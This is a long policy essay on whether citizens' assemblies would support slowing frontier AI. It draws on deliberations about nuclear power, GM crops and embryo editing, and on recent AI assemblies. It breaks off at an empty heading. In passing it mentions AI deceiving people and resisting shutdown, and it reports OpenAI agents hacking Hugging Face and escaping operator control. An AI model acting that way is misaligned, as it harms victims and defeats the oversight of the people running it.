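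Comparing people who know more about AI with people who know less can't show how one person's view would change if they learned more. The quiz covered whether AI can already deceive people and act to prevent its own shutdown, so anyone who has read safety advocates' warnings gets a higher score. High scorers were also older and more often college graduates. People who described their own knowledge as advanced or expert differed from low scorers in the opposite direction: 46% of them supported unrestricted development, as did 52% of people working in AI, compared with 39% of low scorers. They may be overconfident, have an interest in the industry, or know something the quiz didn't cover.

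*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports surveys of the same people before and after an event at Harvard in March 2026. The speaker was Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-wrote the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. After his 13-minute talk, Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, and then the audience asked questions. About 180 people came, and 89 completed matching surveys before and after, in which they estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power, assuming that companies carried on largely unimpeded.

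The mean answer rose only modestly, from 50.5% to 56.9%, although the median moved from the 40–60% band to the 60–80% band. Of the 89 respondents, 54 did not change their answer, 29 raised it and 6 lowered it. The 15 who had previously heard only a little about the subject moved most, with nine raising their estimate and none lowering it. Of the ten self-described experts, two lowered their estimate and none raised it.

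This is mild evidence that the case for extinction risk can persuade people who are new to it, as most members of an assembly would be. But the audience had chosen to attend an event about a book with that title, and 93% of them already agreed that reducing extinction risk from AI should be a global priority. There was no control group, the main speaker co-wrote the study, and no one on stage was assigned to argue the opposite case. Kestin and Soares also did not ask about a pause, and someone who thinks the risk is 70% can still believe that a pause would fail or would let somebody worse take the lead.

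Organisers of proper deliberations have asked citizens about subjects other than slowing frontier AI. In October 2025, for *A National Deliberation on AI Policies*, the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab brought together 202 people from across the United States and 52 from Colorado, and compared their answers with those of control groups. This is the right kind of design, but the subject was Colorado's Consumer AI Act, which concerns algorithms that make decisions about people. Snohomish County's assembly dealt only with local government. *Toward Representative AI Governance* (Rose, 2026) lists other American exercises, including Utah's Common Ground Panels and Engaged California, but reports no vote from any of them on the pace of AI development.

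There is no known published deliberation in which randomly selected people considered a pause, a ban or extinction risk. The claim that informed citizens would support slowing frontier AI is therefore untested. The campaigners' assembly in Britain may have covered the pace of AI development, but its organisers were not neutral. The closest evidence comes from deliberations about other technologies, such as nuclear power and genetically modified crops.

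### A study that could settle it

Researchers could test the claim fairly directly. They would invite people at random to discuss public policy, without mentioning AI, so that people worried about AI would be no more likely than others to accept. Everyone who accepted would answer a questionnaire. Researchers would then randomly assign half of them to deliberate and half to a control group that answered the same questions on the same dates but attended nothing. News during the study, such as an AI system escaping, would reach both groups, so the difference between their answers would still measure the effect of deliberating. A third group could read the briefing without discussing it, which would separate the effect of information from that of conversation.

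Balanced evidence is harder to arrange. Supporters and opponents of a pause could each choose half the speakers and check the other side's briefing for errors. But equal time may mislead members about how researchers' views are distributed. In a 2023 survey that Kestin and Soares cite, the median AI researcher put the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment at 5%, and the mean estimate was 16.2%. Members should see the full range of estimates and the strongest case for both high and low ones.

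The researchers would also pre-register the main question by publishing its wording and their planned analysis before anyone meets. Otherwise they could ask about pace in many ways and report only the answer they preferred. Support for a halt already ranges from 21% to 64% in American polls. A reasonable question would offer five options: speed up, continue under present rules, continue under mandatory standards, slow down, or pause until independent scientists judge it safe to go on. The researchers would then ask people who chose to slow down or pause whether they would still choose that if China did not do the same.

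The plan should also state whether the study is testing the claim that the arguments persuade people or the claim that most informed people support a pause. If deliberation raised support from 30% to 45%, the first claim would be right and the second wrong. Testing the first requires the control group, while testing the second depends more on how closely the deliberators resemble the public.

An ordinary assembly is too small for this comparison. The researchers would need about 390 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point difference, at the usual 5% significance level and with opinion near an even split. Adjusting for people's initial answers to the earlier questionnaire would reduce that number, while members' influence on others at the same table would increase it. The citizens' juries in the Institute for Government's figures cost about £1,800 a member, so 390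 deliberators would cost very roughly £710,000, a little less than the average full assembly.

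## Has deliberation made citizens more cautious about other technologies?

Pull the Plug's demand for binding assemblies split people who worry about AI risk. In an online discussion in February 2026, one of them predicted that carrying out whatever an assembly decided on AI would probably end in disaster, because much of the public is badly misinformed about vaccines, genetically modified crops and nuclear power. Another replied that assembly members are better placed to judge than the general public, because experts explain the details to them and organisers pay them to attend, which gives them time to absorb the information.

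Governments have asked groups of citizens to deliberate on nuclear power and genetically modified (GM) crops, and the results are a test of these predictions. The sceptic's examples are mostly of people fearing a technology too much, so if the sceptic is right, members should stay afraid after the briefing or become more so. If the reply is right, they should learn and reach conclusions they can defend, whether cautious or not. Even then, safety advocates could be disappointed, because well-briefed members might vote to go ahead.

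### Reactors in South Korea and Japan

Moon Jae-in became president of South Korea in 2017 after promising to phase out nuclear power. Two reactors, Shin-Kori 5 and 6, were then 29.5% complete and had already cost about $1.4 billion, according to Nuclear Engineering International. Moon halted construction. After an outcry over the wasted money and lost jobs, he agreed to let a public deliberation recommend whether to finish the reactors.

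Participedia, an online database of public participation projects, describes the process. A government-appointed committee surveyed about 20,000 people, of whom 5,981 were willing to take part. It drew 500 of them by lottery, balancing the group by sex, age and existing opinion on the reactors so that neither side could dominate by volunteering in larger numbers. The members had a month to study. Each side wrote a chapter of a 70-page sourcebook, and nuclear experts checked the figures. The opponents' chapter came first in half the copies. In October the members met for three days to question both sides.

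Of the 471 who voted at the end, 59.5% wanted to finish the reactors and 40.5% wanted to abandon them. But 53.2% wanted South Korea to use less nuclear power in the long run, while 35.5% wanted to keep relying on it. World Nuclear News' *South Korean president accepts public decision* (2017) reported that Moon accepted the verdict on the two reactors and said the country would build no more after them.

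This is strong evidence against the sceptic. The members voted against the known wishes of the government that had convened them, even though some commentators had complained that halting construction beforehand put pressure on them to vote no. They still rated safety 6.7 out of 7 for importance, ahead of a stable electricity supply at 6.33. The majority was also well outside the 3.6-point margin of error reported in VnExpress' *S.Korea survey backs restarting construction of 2 nuclear reactors*.

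The process had faults. The Diplomat's *South Korea’s Nuclear Energy Debate* (2017) criticised the short time for deliberation and the lack of attention to people living near the plant. Small groups of nine or ten people met for an hour at a time, which left about six minutes per person, and they spent part of the hour agreeing on a question for the speakers. A supporter of Moon's energy policy complained in The Dissolve's *Nuclear twins born out of a wrong question* that the number of reactors was set to rise. A vote on two part-built reactors is a narrow way to consult people about energy.

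Japan had used the same method, a deliberative poll, five years earlier, in August 2012, about 17 months after the Fukushima disaster. In a deliberative poll, organisers survey randomly selected people before and after they study and discuss a subject. The government asked roughly 285 people whether nuclear power should supply 0%, 15%, or 20 to 25% of Japan's electricity in 2030. It had supplied 26% in 2010. The Japan Times' *Nuclear option nixed by 50% on energy policy poll* (2012) reports that support for zero rose from 32.6% to 41.1% after participants read the briefing materials, and then to 46.7% after two days of discussion. More than half of the rise came before the participants met.

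*Nuclear energy policy and national deliberative poll* reports that the participants also became better informed but could find no authority they trusted on the key questions, not even nuclear specialists. Three reactors had melted down, so this distrust was not a sign of ignorance. Events outside the poll may also have caused some of the shift. White (2015), in *Japan’s 2012 National Debate on Energy and Environment Policy*, describes weekly anti-nuclear protests in Tokyo that summer, which drew around 100,000 people at a time by the organisers' count.

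The Japanese government then adopted a goal of running no reactors by the end of the 2030s, though the Cabinet promised only to take it into account. The opposition won the election that December and dropped the goal.

The two polls seem to contradict each other, but *Nuclear Policy Decision Making and Deliberative Democracy* (Matsui, 2020) suggests why the Korean one deserves more weight. Japan's participants were far less representative of the population, its organisers did not involve the interested parties, and its government was less committed to the result. The polls also asked different questions. The Koreans were deciding whether to scrap reactors the country had already partly paid for, while the Japanese were choosing a target 18 years away. On the long-term question, where the two polls are easier to compare, both groups leaned towards less nuclear power.

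### GM food in Britain

The British case that opponents of GM crops cite most is *GM Nation?*, a government-sponsored public debate in 2003 on whether to grow them commercially. Because anyone could attend its meetings, it was not a mini-public. It held 400 to 700 local meetings and received about 37,000 feedback forms, according to The Open University. Of those who responded, 54% never wanted GM crops grown in Britain and 2% would accept them in any circumstances, according to *Most Britons oppose GM crops*, a page on the anti-GM campaign site GMWatch. New Statesman (2003) had warned that organised supporters and opponents would probably dominate the debate.

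Self-selection can distort a result badly. During the Japanese debate of 2012, the government also invited written comments. White reports that nearly 90% of the 89,124 comments favoured giving up nuclear power, almost twice the share of randomly selected participants who chose zero nuclear power, although the two questions were not quite the same.

The organisers of *GM Nation?* foresaw the problem and set up ten closed groups, which excluded anyone with much prior knowledge of GM or involvement in the controversy. The groups met at the beginning and end of the debate, and members had two weeks between meetings to look into the subject. They also hardened against GM. This is the best evidence in *GM Nation?* that learning made people more cautious, and much better than the feedback forms. But the members chose their own reading, and the debate's steering board acknowledged that most had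 relied on second-hand accounts of research, often from interested parties, without checking them (GMWatch's *UK public strongly rejects GM foods* reproduces its report). An assembly's organisers would have given members balanced evidence and let them question experts.

Researchers who evaluated the debate commissioned a separate survey of 1,363 people. Ipsos' *GM Food* reports that 85% thought too little was known about the long-term effects on health, yet 45% thought GM crops could benefit consumers and 56% that they could help people in developing countries. FoodNavigator's *British opposition to GM over-estimated, claims report* (2004) says Nick Pidgeon, who directed the evaluation, concluded that the concern was real and widespread but that outright opposition was probably lower than it had appeared in the debate.

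Three small juries also considered GM that year. The Food Standards Agency asked 15 people from Slough, chosen as a cross-section of society, whether GM food should be available to buy in the UK. After three days they said yes, citing confidence in safety measures, freedom of choice and moving with the times (FoodNavigator's *FSA jury finds GM foods 'not guilty'* (2003)). The vote was nine to six, and all 15 wanted effective labelling, according to GMWatch's *GM jury challenges FSA panel on labelling*. This vote is weak evidence of wider public opinion, because if the country had been evenly divided, 15 people drawn at random would still have produced at least nine votes in favour about 30% of the time.

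Juries of volunteers in Newcastle and St Albans heard witnesses over six weeks. *GM jury calls for 'moratorium' on crops* (2003) reports that both wanted Britain to continue its moratorium on commercial GM crops. The Slough jurors may have agreed. In *Food Standards Agency hides unanimous findings of citizens jury*, GMWatch accuses the agency of concealing that all 15 opposed growing GM crops in the UK for the time being. The agency replied in The Grocer that every juror had approved the press release, which mentioned their concerns about crops and the environment.

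If the accusation is right about what the jurors thought, their views were still consistent. Shoppers can avoid labelled GM food, but a farmer cannot easily avoid pollen from next door. People may tolerate a technology that others can use without involving them, and resist one that they cannot opt out of. With frontier AI, people can decline to use a chatbot but could not opt out of the consequences if a company lost control of a much more powerful system.

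How far the GM case supports the sceptic depends on whether opposing GM is a mistake. Gaskell, Allum and colleagues (2004), in *GM foods and the misperception of risk perception*, note that many people think it is, since scientific assessments have found no risks unique to GM food. Adams et al. argue instead that ordinary people often have a good grasp of scientific uncertainty. Participants in *GM Nation?* also distrusted the government and multinational companies, according to Times Higher Education's *Better public understanding of GMOs leads to greater scepticism, finds UK study*, and people can feel that distrust without being wrong about biology. Still, the closed groups' views hardened after they read partisan material, as the sceptic fears. Citizens therefore need balanced evidence and a chance to question it, which is roughly what the other person in the online discussion said assemblies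 provide.

### A jury on embryo editing

In September 2022 a British citizens' jury considered a technology with much more obvious benefits, the editing of human embryos for serious genetic conditions. The jurors had to decide whether there are "any circumstances" in which the government should consider changing the law to allow it. Wellcome Connecting Science, which commissioned and paid for the jury, belongs to the same company as the Wellcome Sanger Institute, a genome research centre, so it had an interest in the outcome.

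According to Wellcome Connecting Science's *Report of the UK Citizens Jury on Human Embryo Editing* (2022), all 21 jurors had a genetic condition or a close relative with one. The organisers advertised through patient groups and chose jurors at random, within quotas, from 95 eligible applicants. They wanted the jury to resemble the patients who use genetic services rather than the general population. Each juror received £800 for four days.

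The jurors voted 17 to 4 that the government should consider changing the law. On a scale from 0 to 10, 17 of them gave a score of 8 or more. Of the other four, two leaned towards yes and two opposed any change for now. Support grew as they talked, with five jurors giving a score of 9 or 10 on the third day and 13 on the fourth. Nobody asked them to vote before the expert presentations, so these figures show only the effect of the later discussions.

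Several features of the jury made a yes more likely. Some jurors reasonably objected that the word "any" made the question leading, since it is hard to insist that no circumstances would justify even considering something. An AI safety group could get a yes just as easily by asking whether there are any circumstances in which the government should consider slowing AI down.

The organisers also told the jurors to assume that editing would one day be perfectly accurate, so that they could concentrate on ethics. The equivalent for an assembly on frontier AI would be to assume that companies will be able to control whatever they build. That assumption would remove most of the disagreement about slowing down, and a vote to continue would not show whether the members accepted the actual risk.

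Jurors with a genetic condition in the family were not all enthusiastic about editing. Those who had a condition themselves often disagreed with parents, especially parents whose children had died, and some feared that editing would make disabled people's lives seem less valuable. Only seven of the 21 jurors had a condition, and jurors near the bottom of the scale said the group had too few people who had been disabled from birth. Personal experience could divide an assembly on AI too. Patients waiting for a new drug and illustrators losing work both have direct experience of what is at stake, and a commissioner could change the result by inviting more of one than the other.

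The jurors presented 15 recommendations to their sponsor, not to a minister. Among other conditions, they wanted editing to be available only when there was no alternative. GMWatch complained that The Guardian had turned this into a demand that ministers consider changing the law "as a matter of urgency". The complaint was partly unfair, because seven jurors had given the top score, meaning that the government should already be debating a change. But the newspaper's opening line left out the conditions.

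### Do mini-publics favour precaution?

The best-known general claim comes from *Promethean Elites Encounter Precautionary Publics* (2009). Dryzek, Goodin and colleagues examined mini-publics on GM food in France, the United States, Canada, the United Kingdom, Australia and Switzerland, and found that these "almost always" recommended more caution than governing elites favoured. They call the elites Promethean, after the Titan who stole fire for humanity, because elites tend to assume that people can master new technology and should proceed with it.

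Dryzek and colleagues compare citizens with their rulers, rather than with the same citizens before they deliberated. They would find the same gap if ordinary people started out more cautious than ministers and never changed their minds, so their result does not show that deliberation makes people more cautious. The before-and-after evidence is mixed. The Japanese participants and the closed groups in *GM Nation?* became more cautious, while the embryo jurors became less so. Matsui reports that deliberation in South Korea strengthened support both for finishing the reactors and for phasing out nuclear power.

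The gap between public opinion and current policy may be enough for AI safety advocates. Quinnipiac found that 77% of Americans already want frontier development slowed or stopped, so an assembly that left opinion unchanged would still favor much more caution than current policy does. Less encouragingly, Dryzek and colleagues observe that deliberations like these may change policy very little, and they wonder why elites sponsor them at all.

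A cautious verdict on AI is weak evidence that AI is dangerous if assemblies are almost as likely to recommend caution about safe technologies as about dangerous ones. Suppose, for illustration, that they recommended caution on 90% of dangerous technologies and 80% of safe ones. Someone who initially thought AI equally likely to be dangerous or safe would, after a cautious verdict, raise the probability of danger only from 50% to 0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.8), or about 53%. If assemblies recommended caution on only 30% of safe technologies, the same verdict would raise it to 75%. Cases like Shin-Kori, in which citizens said yes, therefore make a future cautious verdict more informative. Advocates who dismiss the public's fear of GM food as ignorance need some reason to think that assembly members would judge AI better if they want to cite the public's fear of AI as evidence.

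### When citizens said yes

| Case | Benefit members could see | What a cautious vote meant | Who took part | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea, 2017 | Stable electricity supply | Abandoning part-built reactors | 471 people, by lottery | 59.5% to finish them |
| Japan, 2012 | Electricity, but soon after a disaster | Giving up nuclear power by 2030 | About 285 people, by lottery | 46.7% for zero, up from 32.6% |
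| Slough GM jury, 2003 | More choice in shops | Keeping GM food off sale | 15 people, as a cross-section | 9 to 6 for sale |
| Newcastle and St Albans GM juries, 2003 | Little for consumers | Continuing a moratorium | Volunteers | Both for continuing it |
| UK embryo-editing jury, 2022 | Sparing children a serious disease | Leaving a ban alone | 21 patients and relatives | 17 to 4 for considering a change |

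One explanation is that people dislike disrupting the status quo. That would explain the results in South Korea, where a cautious vote would have written off $1.4 billion, and in Newcastle and St Albans, where a cautious vote meant leaving a moratorium in place. But it doesn't explain why the embryo jury wanted the government to reconsider an existing ban, or why support grew in Japan for giving up an established source of power.

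Whether participants could see a clear benefit seems to explain more of the difference. The jurors in the embryo case could picture a child spared a disease they knew, and the Koreans cited stable electricity as a main reason for finishing the reactors. GM crops in 2003 mostly promised advantages to farmers and seed companies. In Japan the benefit of electricity was just as visible, but the country had recently been through the Fukushima disaster. This explanation is only a reasonable guess, because there are few cases and they differ in country, in how participants were selected and in what they were asked.

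If the guess is right, AI has an advantage that GM crops lacked, because many assembly members would already use it. But they could keep the benefits without more powerful systems. A pause on frontier development would leave existing models in use, so it is more like Moon's decision to build no more reactors than like abandoning Shin-Kori 5 and 6. The Korean members leaned towards restraint on new reactors but voted against abandoning those two. AI companies would compare a pause to abandoning the two reactors, and would point to the data centres and training runs they had already paid for. An assembly's answer might depend heavily on which comparison members found more accurate.

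None of the cases matches the harm that safety advocates fear most, which has no precedent. People deliberating on nuclear power could look at Fukushima and at decades of reactors that ran safely. GM food is closer, because its critics feared long-term effects that nobody had observed, and most people in the 2003 survey thought too little was known about them. The Cambridge residents who considered recombinant DNA in 1976 also faced an unprecedented danger, but they let the research proceed under safeguards. A lack of precedent can make some people more careful and lead others to think the danger is imaginary.

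It also makes expert briefings less useful. An engineer can tell an assembly how often reactors have failed, but an AI researcher can offer only experiments, incidents such as the attack on Hugging Face, and arguments about systems that do not exist yet. Members who cannot check those arguments against a record will have to decide whom to believe. The Slough jurors had confidence in the safety measures and narrowly accepted GM food. The Japanese participants trusted nobody, and their support for giving up nuclear power grew. An assembly's conclusions about frontier AI may therefore depend more on whether members trust the companies, and the officials who check their work, to notice trouble in time than on how frightening the case for extinction sounds.

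## Would an assembly put present harms ahead of catastrophic risk?

Members of an assembly can weigh the case for catastrophic risk only if somebody presents it to them. In February 2025, just after a new coalition announced citizens' assemblies on AI around the world, an AI safety advocate warned online that most of those outside Britain and the United States would barely cover safety. The advocate expected politicians to then take the subject less seriously, because citizens had discussed AI at length and hardly mentioned safety.

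This prediction is that members might neglect catastrophic risk and that officials might treat that neglect as the public's verdict. Either part could be wrong even if the other is right.

### A climate assembly in the early 1970s

The advocate compared the plan to an imagined world climate assembly in the early 1970s. Its members might reasonably have concluded that air pollution was important and that climate change was a long-term problem. Once warming became urgent, people could have replied that the world had already asked its citizens, and that they had put air pollution first. The advocate thought a lasting mistake of this kind was unlikely with AI, but likely enough to act on, since the planned assemblies might be the only global deliberation on AI ever held.

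The same advocate doubted that an assembly would lead governments to commit to much. But even an assembly too weak to bring about a policy could help block one, because a government can follow advice that a danger is far off by doing nothing. Governments will therefore follow that advice more often than advice to stop a training run.

The analogy is less convincing about what happens afterwards. Congress passed the US Clean Air Act of 1970 with visible pollution in mind, and in 2007 the Supreme Court ruled that greenhouse gases counted as air pollutants under it. The law could then be used against climate change, a larger problem than the one it was written for. But that took 37 years, which is longer than most safety advocates think we have with AI.

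The coalition has moved slowly. The French consultancy Missions Publiques and the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab launched it at the Paris AI summit. Missions Publiques' *A Coalition for Inclusive AI* describes a planned first cycle of local assemblies and deliberative polling for more than 10,000 people in over 100 countries, and lists support from the French, Swiss and British governments. The target was ambitious, but an earlier Missions Publiques project on the future of the internet had involved more than 5,500 people in 77 countries, according to Democracy Without Borders, which campaigns for global democracy. The advocate had heard that the AI assemblies would begin in June 2025. In April 2026 Missions Publiques still described the first cycle as an aim, and no results from it appear to be public. The coalition's only reported exercise is a pilot with about 70 students in Paris.

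A single early verdict on AI that nobody revisits looks less likely than it did in 2025, because others have started similar work. The United Nations held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva in July 2026, with delegations from 163 countries, and will hold a second in May 2027. Connected by Data (2026), one of the organisers, reports that the Citizens' Track on AI launched at a roundtable in Geneva that week, and presents public deliberation as a way to carry the UN's work forward between meetings.

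### Forty people in Switzerland

The prediction about members is easier to test, because smaller assemblies with a broad brief have already met. The EPFL AI Center, at a technical university in Lausanne, held one over four days in November 2025 for 40 people from French-speaking Switzerland. The members chose their own subjects, identifying eight clusters of issues and cutting them to five: the role of the state, access and education, work, telling human output from AI output, and responsible practices. None of the five is about catastrophic risk, according to the EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026).

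The organisers had surveyed 734 residents beforehand and drew the assembly's members from respondents who volunteered. The survey measured residents' views before any deliberation, not the assembly's conclusions. Of those surveyed, 81% were very or extremely concerned about malicious uses such as hacking, 77% about deepfakes and disinformation, 65% about privacy, 63% about AI becoming too powerful or uncontrollable, and 59% about job losses. Respondents could also pick up to two priorities for Swiss AI policy. Preventing uncontrolled or dangerous AI received 21.3% of the answers, and preventing unemployment and supporting workers received 9.1%.

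Before the assembly, slightly more people worried about loss of control than about unemployment, yet work became one of the five issues and loss of control did not. This looks like dilution, but deliberation may not have caused it. Only about a quarter of the respondents volunteered, so the 40 members may have had different worries from the start.

What the members heard may also have influenced them. The epidemiologist Marcel Salathé, who co-directs the centre, explained the history of AI, how it works, the data and energy it needs, and Swiss initiatives. Two members of parliament covered digital sovereignty, governance, data security and regulation. The organisers don't list catastrophic risk among the topics.

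The members did share part of the concern. In their preamble, they called for limits on "the autonomous decision-making capacity of AI systems" and for control over AI rather than dependence on it. Taken literally, this would restrain AI companies more than anything else in the document, because they are competing to build agents that act on their own. But none of the proposals includes a way to do this, so a minister could carry out all of them without acting on that request.

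The organisers count 20 proposals, but the final list contains 19. The table sorts them by their likely effect on frontier AI.

| Effect on frontier development | Proposals | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Would restrain it, at least slightly | A levy on providers whose AI causes lasting job losses; a right for authors to refuse AI use of their work; stronger copyright; legislation and an independent audit body | 4 |
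| Would not affect it | Public education, expert advice and social activities (5); retraining and help for workers (3); a federal AI office and cooperation with citizens and experts (2); a label for human-made work (2); a cybercrime task force (1) | 13 |
| Would speed it up, at least slightly | More national and international AI research; lasting funds for AI research and development | 2 |

The count of four in the first row is generous. The levy would make automation a little less profitable, and the copyright measures could limit training data, but the members did not propose any of them to slow AI down, so a stricter reader would count zero. The two proposals in the last row would mostly fund research at Swiss institutions, including EPFL itself, which are far from the frontier. Some of the money would go to research on social and ethical questions. On either count, the assembly would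 have barely changed the pace of frontier AI.

### Sixty people in Brussels

A Belgian citizens' panel came closer to asking for speed. Sixty people chosen by lottery met over three weekends between February and April 2024. The government asked them how AI should develop in Europe, what its risks and opportunities were, and what Europeans should focus on for the next five years. *A Citizens’ View of Artificial Intelligence within the EU* (2024), from the Belgian Presidency of the Council of the EU, sets out their nine key messages on work, education, economic power, research, the environment, deepfakes, Europe's position in the world, global agreements and human involvement in decisions.

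The members wanted governments and private funds to invest more in European AI, because they thought current spending was too low for Europe to lead. They also wanted global agreements on AI and cited those on nuclear weapons and landmines as precedents. They suggested that willing countries could start and others could join later. A safety advocate would welcome that mechanism, but the members wanted to use it for ethics (including AI in armed conflict), the climate impact of AI and social justice. They also worried that agreements might slow European development and give other powers an advantage.

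They also became more comfortable with AI. On a five-point scale, average trust in AI rose from 2.6 to 3.8 and worry about its development fell from 3.5 to 2.8. The Swiss members also reported a more favourable view of AI at the end. Neither result had a control group, but both give advocates reason to doubt that learning about AI will alarm people.

Petit and Oleart (2026), two political scientists who observed the Belgian panel, blame its design. *Citizenwashing EU Tech Policy* argues that the organisers treated the development of AI as inevitable, which put any challenge to it outside the panel's scope. Most of the more than 40 experts came from research, consulting and business. After members voiced a lot of criticism of AI in the early sessions, the organisers changed the speakers for the last session to "re-balance" this criticism. Petit and Oleart call the exercise citizenwashing,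 meaning the use of a panel to make existing policy look publicly approved.

If they are right, the panel is poor evidence of what citizens would put first if left to themselves. It also fits the advocate's prediction less well than it first appears, because many present harms were left out too. Petit and Oleart complain that the panel heard nothing about the badly paid workers in poorer countries on whose labour AI depends, and that experts on data rights and trade unions were absent. On their account, both kinds of concern lost out to Europe's competitiveness.

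This case also gives some support to the second half of the prediction, about officials. The Presidency wrote that the nine messages "reflect the current perception of AI among Belgian citizens", although the 60 members came from the 7% of invited people who agreed to take part. But the officials did not use the panel to play down the risks of AI. The press release, published by Press Club Brussels as *Citizens’ panel on AI aims to close gap between citizens and politics*, told policymakers that there was still some gap between citizens' concerns and the EU's AI Act. For example, the members wanted the law to treat deepfakes as high risk.

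### A thousand Americans and a list of risks

In June 2023 the Collective Intelligence Project, an American non-profit, ran a public consultation on AI risk, and OpenAI promised to consider the results and respond. The organisers called it an alignment assembly, but it was closer to a survey. A demographically representative group of 1,000 Americans chose online between pairs of statements, each describing something people might want to ensure so that AI is safe for the public. Participants could also add their own statements. Six of them later talked with OpenAI staff.

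The Collective Intelligence Project's *Participatory AI Risk Prioritization* (2023) sorts the 136 statements into 15 categories and ranks them by how often people preferred them. The top category was oversight, which includes whether people can control AI systems. "Advanced AI", which includes systems taking over or developing a survival instinct, came sixth. Four of the categories are about how to govern AI. Among the 11 that describe a type of risk, advanced AI came third, behind misuse and unreliable performance and ahead of social and economic harms such as lost jobs.

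So these participants did not put every present harm first. They were less keen on drastic measures, and the statement that AI models "should be regulated like nuclear weapons" finished third from the bottom. The moderators also removed a statement that humankind should not be dabbling in AI at all, because nobody could act on it. That left the strongest opponents of AI with one fewer statement to vote for.

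The organisers had written 92 of the 136 statements, so catastrophic risk was on the list whether or not participants would have thought of it, and they placed it fairly high. In Switzerland, where members built the agenda themselves, it was absent. The two exercises differ in country, date and method, but together they suggest that a broad brief lowers the priority of catastrophic risk more because the topic may never reach the agenda than because people dismiss it when they see it.

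### Room for both

The usual reply to the fear of dilution is that worrying about one harm doesn't stop people worrying about another. The best evidence is from Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. According to DIZH, a Zurich research programme on digitalisation, they ran three online experiments that presented the risks of AI in different ways to more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. People who read dramatic warnings remained just as alert to current problems. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, treats this as one case of a general rule.

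But Hoes and Gilardi tested whether talk of extinction crowds out attention to present harms. An advocate who fears dilution has the opposite worry, that three weekends on deepfakes and school curricula will crowd out attention to extinction. The experiments didn't test that. Hoes also reported that participants consistently put current threats such as bias, misinformation and job loss ahead of existential ones, as such an advocate would predict.

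An assembly can also leave out a risk that worries its members, because it can cover only so many issues. The Swiss members had room for five. If all 40 had been very worried about loss of control but had ranked it sixth, the report would have left it out, and a reader would have concluded that none of them were worried about it. Lack of time also limited the discussion of present harms. The Belgian members admitted that they had not reached a developed view on economic power, and proposed a separate panel on it.

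Some policies address both present harms and catastrophic risk. An audit body that can inspect a model for bias already has the staff, access and legal powers it would need to test whether the model can plan a cyberattack. The Swiss members asked for such a body, though mainly to check ethical compliance. The Belgian members wanted the EU to be able to examine training data and force companies to withdraw systems that broke its rules. An advocate whose subject is not in the top five could still persuade members to add tests for dangerous capabilities to an audit proposal, which may be more useful than a separate paragraph on extinction.

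Incident reporting has even more overlap between present harms and catastrophic risk. When OpenAI's agents hacked into Hugging Face, the attack was both a cybercrime with a victim and a case of AI systems escaping their operators' control. A duty to report it would have helped both the police and safety researchers. Legal liability has less overlap. A company that expects to pay damages for a faulty medical system will test it more carefully, but no one can collect damages after a catastrophe that kills everyone who could sue. Liability reduces catastrophic risk mostly by making companies pay for smaller accidents that might come before a catastrophe.

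Companies could comply with all three policies and still race to build more powerful systems. Audits before a product goes on sale would also come too late to prevent an accident during training or internal testing, which is where the Hugging Face attack began. Measures against present harms can make frontier AI safer, but they don't settle how fast it should be developed.

Campaigners may still gain support by starting with present harms. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that messages about extinction have not produced lasting public mobilisation, while concern rises when campaigners talk about jobs, relationships and mental health. They tested messages on 1,063 people to check this. More concern about jobs could lead assembly members to back a slowdown or, as it did in Switzerland, retraining.

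A narrow question would deal with dilution more directly. If members were asked under what conditions companies may train systems more powerful than today's, they could not fill their report with topics such as copyright and sports clubs. They could still discuss unemployment or deepfakes, but as reasons for or against building such systems. However, whoever sets the question would gain considerable influence over the answer.

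### If citizens put present harms first

To call a focus on present harms "dilution" is to assume that catastrophic risk should come first. Informed citizens might disagree for good reasons. Present harms are certain and fall on identifiable people, whereas researchers dispute the chance of extinction. A member could accept a 5% chance of catastrophe and still think that her government should deal with fraud and job losses first, particularly if she doubts that it can do anything about the larger danger. Assemblies exist to choose between such priorities, so safety advocates who would accept only one ranking have no reason to ask citizens for theirs.

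One objection is that an assembly leaves out young children and people not yet born, who would also suffer in a catastrophe but can't be selected by lottery. The Belgian organisers addressed this a little by aiming to give a third of the places to people aged 16 to 25, partly because younger children have no vote. But future people also have an interest in a stable climate and a decent education, and they might not all rank extinction first.

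An assembly could also rank present harms such as hacking above extinction and still recommend slowing AI development because of those harms. The Americans in Quinnipiac's poll worried more about people misusing AI than about AI agents acting by themselves, yet most wanted frontier development slowed or stopped.

The Swiss and Belgian results don't show what informed citizens would put first, because neither group is known to have heard the case for catastrophic risk and voted on it. To find out whether members would reject that case or had just left it out, organisers would have to hold a vote on a specific measure, such as a pause, after members had heard both sides. If 30 of 40 members then put jobs and deepfakes first, advocates could still argue that those members were wrong, but could no longer say that they hadn't heard the case for catastrophic risk.

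## Who could capture an assembly on AI?

An assembly is captured when an interested party controls the process, for example by setting its question, so that the result serves that party instead of reflecting the participants' own judgement. AI companies, governments and AI safety advocates all have a stake in the answer, and so a motive to try this.

### Points of capture

Someone can capture an assembly largely through the wording of its question, without rigging the vote. If a commissioner asks how companies should introduce AI agents responsibly, members have no natural way to say that the companies should wait.

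The budget matters because members who run out of time are more likely to accept whatever text the staff give them. *Learnings from South Australia's Nuclear Fuel Cycle Jury* (Carson, 2017) describes a jury that ran short of time. Carson was research director of the newDemocracy Foundation, the Australian non-profit that designed the jury. A tight political timetable and the cost of bringing people in from the countryside squeezed six days of meetings into three weekends. Sessions overran on the fifth day, which left the jurors less time to write their report.

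Organisers can also steer members through the choice of speakers, as critics said of the Belgian panel, or through what the speakers talk about. On the first day of that South Australian jury, speakers explained how a royal commission had reached its findings. They said much less about what the government would build, a concrete bunker the size of a stadium, several hundred metres underground. An AI company could similarly spend a morning on its safety procedures without describing the system it plans to train.

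Whoever writes an assembly's report can soften its conclusions. The South Australian jurors wrote their own report, in small groups that each covered one point in one page. This is slow, but it leaves an editor little room to change what the jurors concluded.

Finally, the commissioner decides which recommendations to adopt. A government that accepts 18 of 20 can announce that it has accepted 90%, even if the two it rejected were the only ones that would have slowed frontier AI.

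### What companies asked, and what they changed

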